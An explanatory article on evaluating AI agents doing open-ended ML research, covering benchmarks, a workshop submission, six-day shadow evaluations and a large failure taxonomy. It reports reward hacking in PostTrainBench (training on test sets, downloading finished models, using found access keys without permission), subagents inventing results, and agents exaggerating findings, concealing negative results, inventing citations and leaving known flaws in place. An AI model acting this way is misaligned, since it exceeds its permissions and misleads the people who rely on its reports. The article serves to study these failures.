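# Where AI agents fail on open-ended machine learning research

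## What is open-ended machine learning research, and how are AI agents tested on it?

Machine learning is a way of building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Machine learning research is largely experimental. A researcher has an idea about why a system behaves as it does, or how to improve it, writes code to test the idea, trains one or more systems, and interprets the results. Since 2024, several groups have given growing parts of this work to AI agents, which use a language model to write and run code on their own, and have measured how far the agents get.

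A machine learning research task is *open-ended* when the agent has no automatic score to show whether it is getting closer to the goal. Picking a question worth asking is open-ended in this sense, and so is noticing that an approach has failed. Raising a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is *verifiable*, because a program can measure the accuracy and the agent can keep trying things until it improves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on AI systems soon doing AI research, while most recent work on whether they can do it uses verifiable tasks. They also say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a well-specified metric.

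### A small research project, step by step

In 2025 the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, produced a short paper about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) published the original idea, two of the reviews and the faults they later found in the code.

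The *question* was how to make networks better at new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned to work out 3 + 4 and 2 × 5 may still get 3 + 4 × 5 wrong. There is no score for choosing this question over another.

The *hypothesis* concerned the way a network reads an expression. It takes one symbol at a time and turns each into a list of numbers, an embedding. The AI Scientist-v2 proposed that networks would combine parts better if the embeddings changed less from one symbol to the next. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, so the proposal amounts to adding a penalty to it:

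loss = error on the task + λ × (change in embedding between successive symbols)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Whether this guess is sensible is again a matter of judgment, and all the human reviewers wanted a clearer reason why it should work.

The researcher then chooses a *baseline*, the existing method that the new one must beat. The natural choice is the same network with λ set to zero. Almost any method can look good against a weak baseline, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that the baseline was weak.

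The *experiment* trains both versions on artificial arithmetic expressions and measures how often each gets the answer right on a *held-out test set* (examples the researcher keeps out of training so that a network cannot succeed by memorising them). This step does have a score, which a program can compute in seconds.

Somebody then has to interpret the result, which is noisy. Training starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed, and two runs that differ only in the seed end with different accuracies. This variation is called *seed noise*. Suppose, with invented figures, that three seeds of the baseline score 71, 74 and 69 percent and three seeds of the new method score 73, 70 and 75. The new method is ahead by 1.3 points on average, but each method varies by 5 points from seed to seed, so the lead is very weak evidence that the new method is better. More seeds would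 help, but they use more computing time, which researchers measure in *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one GPU (the type of chip that does most of the training) running for one hour. In one of the agent runs that Kirgis and colleagues logged, a replication took about 7 GPU-hours per seed, so ten seeds would have taken 70. A program can calculate the spread between seeds, but deciding how much certainty the question needs takes judgment.

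The last task is to choose the *next step*. In the real project, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse, and harder expressions hurt performance with or without it. At this point a researcher could drop the idea, try another type of network, or look for a flaw in the test. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote the finding up as a negative result. Its original plan had also listed tests on machine translation and on turning sentences into formal queries, but the finished paper used only short artificial expressions. That decision affected the paper's value at least as much as any accuracy figure in it, but no score applied to the decision.

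### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, so that it can execute code, read files and act on the results. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness. It includes the tools, the prompts, any memory files and the control loop that determines when to call the model again. One complete attempt at a task is a *run*, and the run's log, code and outputs are its *trajectory*, which researchers can read to find out how the agent reached its result.

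Test results depend on both the model and the scaffold. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on the same data-science competitions with three scaffolds. It earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with a scaffold built for such competitions, which kept prompting the model to improve its score until it reached the 24-hour limit. With the other two, it earned medals in 4.4 percent and 0.8 percent of attempts and tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

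The model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, also limits long runs. The largest current models have a window of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but an agent that works for days, reading papers and error messages, can fill even that. The scaffold then usually replaces the older part of the run with a summary to make room, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it unless the instruction is also in a file and the agent rereads that file.

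### Tasks that a program scores

Most tests of research agents use verifiable tasks. Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench, a typical example, from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives each competition's description and data, and has 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions. A program compares the predictions with answers the agent has not seen, and calculates where the score would have ranked on the competition's leaderboard. In a competition with at least a thousand teams, ranking in the top 10 percent earns a bronze medal.

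Such tests are objective and easy to repeat, so researchers can measure how much luck affects the results. The best agent in the 2024 experiments won a medal in 16.9 percent of competitions when it had one attempt at each, and in 34.1 percent when the best of eight attempts counted. Scores also make progress easy to follow. By June 2026, *EurekAgent* (2026) reported medals in six of seven selected competitions (85.71 percent). This figure is not directly comparable with one for all 75 competitions, because it comes from a single run on each of the seven, all from the benchmark's "Lite" group.

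The weakness of tests scored by a number is that an agent can raise its score in ways that defeat the test's purpose. This is called *reward hacking*. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours and one GPU to train a raw language model, which only continues text, to do well on a given benchmark. Some agents trained on the test set. Others downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they found to generate training data without permission. Catching reward hacking usually requires someone to examine the run as well as the score. Even an honest high score leaves a large part of research untested, because the agent did not have to choose the question or decide what would count as an answer.

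### Blind peer review

In another approach, the agent does everything from the idea to the finished paper. The paper is then submitted to a conference, where reviewers score it without knowing its origin. The task can be fully open-ended, and reviewers hold the paper to the same standard as papers by human authors.

The AI Scientist-v2 paper on embeddings went through this process. With the organisers' consent, the system's developers submitted it and two other papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in the field. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on negative results and reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which. The embeddings paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, and the other two scored too low to be accepted. Lu,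 Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted the embeddings paper. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would average about two acceptances, and at least one would be accepted about 97 percent of the time if the decisions are independent. One acceptance out of three is therefore below average for the workshop, but the sample is too small for this to mean much, since three ordinary submissions would do as badly about one time in five. The developers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

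The developers also selected heavily before submitting anything to reviewers. They chose three of the roughly forty ideas the system generated, ran each several times with different seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Lu and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody edited the papers, and that without the filtering the same papers would have appeared among others at a higher total cost. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the system can ever produce a paper that passes, which Yamada and colleagues say was their question. It doesn't show how often the system does so, which matters more to anyone thinking of relying on it. On MLE-bench, taking the best of eight attempts doubled the success rate, which gives an idea of the size of the effect.

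The AI Scientist team disclosed how many papers it submitted, but Kirgis and colleagues note that developers are not obliged to do so, and that one could submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the acceptances. An acceptance reported without the number of rejections is evidence of little more than that the system produced one paper some reviewers liked.

Reviewers also see the paper and rarely examine the code. When Yamada and colleagues went through the code of the successful submission, they found that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. Yamada and colleagues' summary of the reviews lists complaints about the missing justification, the single type of network and the narrow range of tasks, but does not mention the overlap. Human authors make such mistakes too, and conference reviewing is known to be erratic even for their papers,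 so acceptance is weak evidence that a finding is correct.

### Grading by experts who know the question

The remaining option is to have an agent's work assessed by experts who know an agent produced it and have ample time. Some projects have asked volunteer PhD researchers to assess agent-written reports. Others have sent selected results to outside reviewers who checked the code and tried to replicate the findings. In the most demanding version, the shadow evaluation of Kirgis and colleagues, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the attempt.

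An expert who has spent months on the same question can tell whether an apparent discovery is already in the literature, or whether an experiment was too small to support its conclusion. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot find the answer online or have absorbed it in training, which is a constant worry with public benchmarks. (Solutions to Kaggle competitions are all over the internet, and Chan and colleagues had to disqualify submissions that resembled them too closely.)

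This kind of review is hard to scale. A single review can take days, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Two papers are enough to show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but too few to estimate a failure rate. The graders also know that a machine wrote the work, and they may favour the approach they took themselves. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and logs where they could, which lets outsiders check for bias but does not remove it.

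### From narrow tasks to open ones

Tests of research agents also differ in how much they leave for the agent to decide. Competition tasks like those in MLE-bench leave the least, since the organisers have fixed the question, the data and the measure of success. Research engineering tasks leave somewhat more. The standard example is RE-Bench, in which agents and human experts work on seven engineering problems under time limits. They have more to build than in a competition task, but a program still scores the outcome.

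In reproduction tasks, the agent has to repeat existing research. CORE-Bench supplies the original code and data. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) forbids the use of the original code, so the agent must rebuild the experiments of 20 conference papers from the text. The team worked with the papers' authors to break each reproduction into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all, such as whether the code for a certain comparison exists or whether its result matches the paper. The final score is the weighted share of requirements met. Human grading took tens of hours per paper, so a language model does it instead. The best version had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reproduction tasks can be long and hard, but they aren't open-ended, because the paper already supplies the question and the method.

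Tasks that ask an agent to beat a baseline let it choose its own method and give it a numerical score to improve. One example is PostTrainBench, which *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses and describes as having seven benchmarks and four small starting models, for 28 combinations. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a similar test, AIRS-Bench, with 20 tasks from published papers, no starting code, and 24 hours on one GPU. Its scoring uses the best published result as a reference point and measures the distance to a perfect score on a logarithmic scale. Going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy therefore earns as much as going from 99 to 99.9, because each removes nine tenths of the remaining error. *ResearchGym* (2026) has five tasks, divided into 39 smaller ones, in which the agent must devise a new method for the problem of a recent paper without seeing the paper's method. One run beat the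 human solution, but the agents did not do so reliably.

In the most open-ended tests, the agent has to answer a research question. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to write down what a good follow-up would have to establish. The 15 problems come from across computational science, including machine learning. Some still amount to beating a known method. About half are exploratory, such as finding out where a theory of plasma behaviour stops predicting correctly, and for these the agent must work out which experiment would answer the question before running anything. The agent is graded on the scientists' conditions, which it sees in advance. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition.

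Written conditions make an open question gradable, but a pass would mean only that the work is honest, complete and up to the standard one scientist set. The judge is again a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents tested and passed the honesty check more often than any other, on 11 of its 15 papers. Lee and colleagues analyse the judge's reliability separately, but because it graded its own work alongside that of the other agents, the ranking should be treated with more caution than the finding that all of them fell short.

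## What happens when an agent gets a whole research question for a week?

In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, AI agents spent six days on two research questions that human researchers had already worked on for months. Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

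### The two questions

Language models often have stable patterns of behaviour, which researchers call *personas*. A developer can change a persona by training the model further on text that shows a particular trait. This alters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers can treat the change as a direction:

cheerful direction = weights after training on cheerful text − original weights

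Adding half of this difference to the original model should make it somewhat more cheerful. If traits are independent, adding a cheerful direction and a formal direction should make it both. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, with five co-authors, had been studying whether such directions form a usable map of personas. The agent had to find a way to shift chosen traits by changing weights, show whether the traits combine independently, and test whether they affect a behaviour it had not directly trained. The main alternative is activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

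Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors supplied a question about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables. Such a model reads rows with known answers, for example patients with a diagnosis, together with new rows, and predicts the missing answers in one pass without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm for material drops in accuracy, using only new rows without answers. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes, such as a switch in a column's units, and exploit something specific to these models, so that the same idea would work worse, or not at all, on an ordinary classifier.

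The researchers wrote both questions without hinting at a promising approach.

### Budget and rules

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had 120 hours, 3,000 dollars of model credits, a Linux machine in the cloud and web access. It also had credits for renting GPUs, 500 dollars for the personas question and 100 dollars for the tabular one. The original authors had helped set these GPU budgets. The agent could check its remaining time and money, keep a research log, and start *subagents*, copies of the model that do a side task and report back.

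One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The team also told the agent to consult three outside AI reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. Each agent had one prepaid refine.ink review, worth 60 dollars.

In earlier pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the team barred each agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. Both agents got that approval.

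Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were close to unreadable. They also extended the deadline by 24 hours because both agents had handed in a list of what they would do with more time, along with drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject".

### The personas run

The agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two without testing them. A subagent approved the exploration at the first request, and it ended after five hours.

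The agent had planned for its main finding to be that traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained. An early test showed no such effect, so it dropped the claim and began collecting evidence for the negative result. It repeated the test on several Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, and on Llama 3. The repeats added little because they shared the weaknesses described in Africa's review. The agent had trained its models on small sets of text that it had largely written itself, and the behaviours it hoped to trigger are hard to trigger even under good conditions. Africa thought the training data were largely responsible for the failure.

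The referee subagent scored the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the referee had asked for. One compared changing the weights with a rival steering method on the same training budget, and its result overturned the paper's main claim. In the final version, the agent acknowledged that changing weights gave no better control than activation steering when the two had equal capacity. The agent used the extension for one last attempt, a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped. It had spent $1,130 of its $3,000 in model credits and $392 of its $500 GPU budget.

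### The tabular run

The tabular agent looked for warning signs inside the model, such as how much attention the model paid to each known example. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. Its subagent twice refused to approve the exploration and agreed only on the second day. By then the agent had switched to a different paper, whose thesis would be that no detector of the required kind could work. It committed to this conclusion 40 hours ahead of its own schedule. It never tried a seventh approach, although more than 100 hours remained when the sixth failed.

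The agent spent much of the remaining time on careful checking and revision. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. A repeat of the experiments on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It then put the paper through ten rounds of review and revision, and the referee subagent scored every version 4 out of 10.

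The agent declared its work finished with three and a half hours left. The extension arrived 63 minutes before the original deadline, and the agent submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline. The referee still rated it "Weak Reject", and the agent had 59 percent of its model credits left.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

Nguyen gave the tabular paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject") and marked himself absolutely certain. Africa gave the personas paper 2 ("Reject"), with confidence one level lower.

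Nguyen mainly objected to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tried a handful of internal signals, found that they did not help, and concluded that no internal signal could, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own work that those particular signals fail, so the experiments may well have been right even if the conclusion was not. The paper also claimed that no detector can notice a change in the relation between rows and answers if the rows themselves look the same. That is close to a logical truth, since a detector that sees no answers would have no evidence of the change.

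The paper's one positive result was an alarm based on how confident the model's predictions were. Nguyen judged that the alarm copied published methods, and noted that the main text and the appendix described different procedures. The agent also wrote its own version of a competing method instead of using the public code, so the comparison may have been unfair to that method.

Africa found the paper's basic choices arbitrary. The agent did not explain why it picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not hold when it went to ten traits. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from an associated list. This may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its behaviour has changed more deeply. Africa also said the agent had missed the point of the original project, which was to build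 a space where developers could search for useful personas. The question given to the agent did not mention that goal, and Africa said he would leave this criticism out of a real review.

Both reviewers struggled with the writing. Africa described it as "dense and heavily hedged", and that was after the rewrite.

Africa did find one result significant, mainly because it was unexpected. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained models on the style of such answers without the harmful content, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

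### Five ways the runs went wrong

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the co-authors, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. The paper groups the failures into five categories.

The tabular agent showed poor judgment of what a publishable result needs. It created artificial shifts in real datasets and used naturally shifted data only in a final set of experiments. There its alarm scored 0.60, down from 0.76 on the artificial shifts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the agent had run this test in the first two days, it would have learned how weak the alarm was in time to look for a better one.

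*Uncreative responses to criticism.* The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The tabular agent's referee pointed out that negative results on six hand-designed statistics do not show that internal signals have no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. In both runs, the agents responded to such objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

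Part of the trouble was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws among minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The referee found 10 weaknesses in the first personas draft and 20 in the last, while the score went only from 3 to 4. The Stanford tool, the most lenient reviewer, recommended acceptance all four times the agents used it, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI referee could be used to train better research agents, but they can't tell whether theirs was reliable, since it rejected two bad papers but might have rejected good ones too.

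The agents backtracked locally, by rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but neither ever abandoned its overall plan and started again. The tabular agent changed its goal from building a detector to arguing that one could not exist. It could have started a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts and asked it for a new approach. The agents rarely used subagents this way, though they routinely used them for other work.

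*Poor awareness of time and money.* One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The logs don't show whether this is why the agent stopped early.

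In *instruction drift*, the agent increasingly fails to follow instructions it acknowledged earlier in the run. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page despite an explicit nine-page limit, and NeurIPS rejects overlong papers without review. The tabular agent never used its prepaid refine.ink review. Kirgis and colleagues also count the short exploration as a broken instruction, although their own rule allowed a subagent to waive the 48-hour requirement.

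The headings overlap. For example, an agent that stops early with a rejected paper is misjudging its result, failing to backtrack and wasting its budget. The co-authors disagree about the underlying cause, and some describe the same behaviour as faulty reasoning or as "epistemic lock-in", an inability to abandon a conclusion once reached.

### What the agents did well

The engineering went better than most of the co-authors expected. Both agents reviewed the literature, set up rented GPUs, ran their experiments, fetched reviews through a web browser and an email account, and produced typeset papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that a person had to remove. The literature reviews impressed Africa and Nguyen, who both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

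Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model calls and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented data to support a better story. Both agents gave up attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. One agent made a security mistake by saving an access token in its code repository.

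This fits the same group's earlier result on a pure engineering task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable manual intervention. The agent ran on the same scaffold with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter digest, the whole project cost about $1,000, while development took 45 minutes and cost $25.

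### A second model and a rewritten scaffold

A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that how well an agent budgets time, calls in reviewers and decides when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. AI as Normal Technology agreed that the model and scaffold have to be tested together, and pointed to a further run done for this reason.

In that run, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked on the tabular question in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, with the same budget. The new setup guarded against two of the earlier problems. It kept the instructions in a single file that the agent reread at every turn. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the scaffold passed the review back and restarted the agent.

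This time the agent spent its budget too quickly, using all 3,000 dollars in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up its chosen solution. A few hundred dollars remained for the writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices, experiments too small to support its conclusions and no new contribution. These are the team's own judgments, since the published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers. The run was clearly better in one respect, because the agent found and used a dataset with a real shift in it. The agent also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

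Forcing an agent to continue fixed the early stopping but did not improve how it divided money between exploring, testing and writing. The run is weaker evidence of how good Codex could be, because the team spent much less effort refining its setup than OpenClaw's.

The team also tried using a stronger model to repair the scaffold. After the pilots, they gave Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, the results, a full log and the OpenClaw documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It read too much into a single example, made sweeping changes and swapped rules in and out, none of which seemed to address the main problems. The research agents had a similar habit of drawing large conclusions from small samples. The team could not test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

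Reasoning effort made a visible difference. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 worked on the same two questions with its reasoning switched off. It skimmed the literature and, within a few days, returned unreadable papers that the team did not think worth sending to the experts. The team also revised the scaffold after the pilots, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

### What the co-authors had predicted

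Before the main runs, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted the outcome. They knew the full details of the scaffold but not the research questions. One skipped the question about specific events, so some counts are out of eleven.

| Forecast question | Co-authors' answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authors rate a paper "weak accept" or better? | Median probability 30% | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
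| Will a paper give a novel, defensible answer, or otherwise impress the reviewer? | Median probability 60% | Minor findings of interest, no real answer |
| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes: small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
| Will it get stuck in a loop of errors it cannot resolve? | 9 of 11 expected this | No |
| Will it select or massage results to look better? | 7 of 11 expected this | The team found no evidence of it |
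| Will it misreport an experiment? | 4 of 11 expected this | Subagents did, and the main agent caught it |

The co-authors were too pessimistic about the engineering and honesty. Seven of the twelve had named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and the team later concluded that these were the main cause. Estimates of the chance of a weak accept ranged from 10 percent or less to 95 percent, so the median doesn't reflect how widely the co-authors disagreed.

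MINT Lab's conclusion that both median forecasts held up is generous. Two rejections fit a forecast of 30 percent, but they would fit 10 or 50 percent nearly as well. The agents met the more moderate standard only if impressive engineering and a few side findings count as impressing the reviewer.

### How far the results can be trusted

Two papers are too few to estimate the failure rate. An agent that writes an acceptable paper one time in five would still fail twice in a row about 64 percent of the time. But the kinds of failure were consistent across all five runs, including the pilots.

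The graders were not blind, which could have made them harsher. But anyone can check several of their objections, such as the two conflicting descriptions of one method. The graders are also co-authors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, is an author of the original tabular paper.

The agents could not abstain, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having to hand in something may have pushed the tabular agent towards a negative-results paper. They argue that a human researcher would have started over much earlier, but no human worked on these questions under the same six-day limit. The original authors spent much longer and used far more computing time.

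The OpenClaw bug is harder to dismiss than the team suggests. Their patch restarted the agent's session after each crash and pointed it back to its files with a short summary of the error, so the agent lost the context it had built up. This happened 14 times in the tabular run and 5 times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered, because the two papers were about equally poor. But the agent never used its refine.ink review in the run with 14 resets, and a reset could easily make an agent lose track of an instruction. The resets can't explain all the problems, since the Codex run had many of the same ones.

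The core team discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. A study in which agents fail at research suits that view. To limit the influence of its members' views, the team recruited co-authors with other opinions, reported their disagreements and says it would like committed opponents on the core team of future studies. Outsiders can read both expert reviews in full, but they can check the detailed logs only for the personas run. The tabular paper was still unpublished in August 2026, so the team withheld the logs from the tabular run and the paper the agent wrote.

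## Which failures are the most common?

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave each of eight agents 100 research tasks and labelled the failures in all 800 runs. In the most common failure, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and reported its conclusion anyway.

### The tasks and the agents

The task collection, AutoResearchEval, draws its questions from published papers in biology, chemistry, physics, geophysics, materials science, medicine and scientific computing. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers and had a language model split each into parts, such as what the field already believed, what remained puzzling, the method and the conclusion. They dropped papers that depended on laboratory work or private data, and questions that a single lookup would answer. The agent sees only the existing belief and the puzzle.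 One task asks whether ground temperature is a valid stand-in for air temperature in studies of cities.

Seventy of the tasks are open-ended. The other 30 have a score to improve, such as the best published result on a dataset. Many tasks require machine learning as a tool, but it is not one of the seven fields, so the results are only indirect evidence about machine learning research.

Six of the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Their models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5-mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent tried each task once, with a four-hour limit. On the open-ended tasks, it could search the web, so it could find the paper behind the question. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found the paper, called its design replicable, and then used its own method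 instead.

### How human reading became 45 patterns

Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs, data and reports, and noted whatever went wrong without using a checklist. They grouped their notes into patterns and kept reading until they found no new ones. This produced 45 patterns, each with one of four causes: claims that the code or data do not support, shallow reasoning, shortcuts and misleading reporting, and engineering faults.

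Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed. After five rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A new team might agree less, because these three had spent several rounds settling their differences.

Reading all 800 runs this closely would have cost too much, so the team built an agent to judge them. The judge is Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. It receives everything the run produced and can execute the code to check a number. It writes a free-form report on the problems it finds, and a second pass matches each problem to one of the 45 patterns or to none. On the 50 runs the experts had labelled, the judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a single call to the same model given only the transcript. The judge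 caught about 81 percent of the failures the experts had marked, and about 85 percent of its labels matched theirs.

Someone who reads only the report, and not the code, would miss some failures. In a run on the history of eugenics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such catalogue. A separate automatic grader, which did not compare the report with the code, had given the run full marks.

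Fei and colleagues say in their main text that the patterns came from the experts, but in an appendix they trace the list to the judge's free-form reports. A model may therefore have helped define the categories as well as apply them.

### The main rates

The judge records a *hit* when it considers a pattern established in a run, counting each pattern at most once per run. The 800 runs produced 12,712 hits, almost 16 per run. The table lists some of the most common patterns, then some that vary more between agents.

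| Failure | Runs with this failure | Lowest and highest agent, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds a serious flaw in its own work but does not correct it | 82.5% | 60 to 92 |
| Report exaggerates findings and conceals negative results | 78.1% | 69 to 88 |
| Conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% | 72 to 81 |
| Code differs from the method the agent describes | 72.1% | 54 to 87 |
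| Test is circular or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% | 64 to 74 |
| Agent invents methods or citations in the report | 39.0% | 14 to 66 |
| Code crashes, or gives unstable or unrepeatable numbers | 25.8% | 8 to 44 |
| Agent delivers broken or missing files | 25.1% | 8 to 54 |
| Agent gives up early | 16.1% | 6 to 44 |
| Agent invents results | 15.6% | 3 to 36 |

These percentages are *rates*, the fraction of runs that contain a pattern. Fei and colleagues also report *shares*, the fraction of all hits that a group of patterns accounts for. Engineering faults have a share of only 7.9 percent, or about 1,000 hits, even though about a quarter of runs had crashes or unreliable numbers. The share is small because the average run also had more than 14 hits of other kinds. It also depends on how finely the experts divided each cause, and they gave engineering only 7 of the 45 patterns. If all patterns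 were equally common, engineering would still have a share of about 16 percent, so its patterns are less common than average.

### Flaws that agents found and left in place

One run compared methods of forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. The agent reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4 percent, but the network had learned almost nothing. It scored 0.076 on a measure where 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and the agent noted that scores above 0.6 are typical. In its review of its own paper, the agent called this baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4 percent in the abstract. Retraining the network would have fixed the problem, and so would one extra line comparing the model with a forecast that repeats the last value.

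The instructions to the agents probably raised the rate of this failure. On the open-ended tasks, the agent reviewed its work after writing the paper. It had to add a section naming the weakest point in its argument and the evidence that would change the verdict. The instructions also told it to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak, but the review step did not tell it to repair the flaw, so an agent could do everything that step required and leave the flaw in place. A careful researcher would still fix the paper, so the failure is real, but the rate might have been much lower if the instructions had required a correction.

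The judge's instructions may have raised all the rates. They asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, including at least ten with the execution and three with the self-review. A checking program normally rejected reports with fewer than 28 problems, and after a rejection the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. The judge also had to give evidence for each problem and describe the run's strengths, and its agreement with the experts suggests that it did not invent most of the problems. But a judge with such a quota will find faults in good work too. Fei and colleagues give no comparable count for papers by human researchers, so we don't know how many of the 16 hits a competent scientist's work would also receive.

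They also warn that the judge is less reliable on patterns that require seeing the agent's reasoning. Uncorrected flaws, the most common pattern, are one of these. The published kappa is an average over all patterns, so it doesn't show how reliable the judge was on uncorrected flaws.

### Overclaiming and unsupported conclusions

The label for concealed negative results also covers milder cases, such as disclosing a poor result but playing it down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two systems for detecting objects in images, which scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. Its headline claim was a 9.8-fold improvement. It acknowledged that both scores were low but called the relative comparison "the robust finding". A careful reader could tell from the scores that neither detector worked, but the headline claim was misleading.

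This may explain an apparent conflict with the six-day runs. Claude Opus 4.8 received the label in 86 of its 100 runs, while Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had hidden or misrepresented data. Both can be true if most of the 86 reports had slanted headlines and few left out data, but the label does not distinguish these two faults. The six-day agents also had much more time to revise, and AI reviewers pushed them to narrow their claims.

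In other runs, the experiment could not support the conclusion. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 counted how often three technical terms appeared together in a collection of papers. It found 29 cases, compared with about 51 expected by chance, and took this as confirmation that researchers had studied the three subjects in isolation. But narrow terms tend to cluster in separate groups of papers anyway, which could easily explain the low count.

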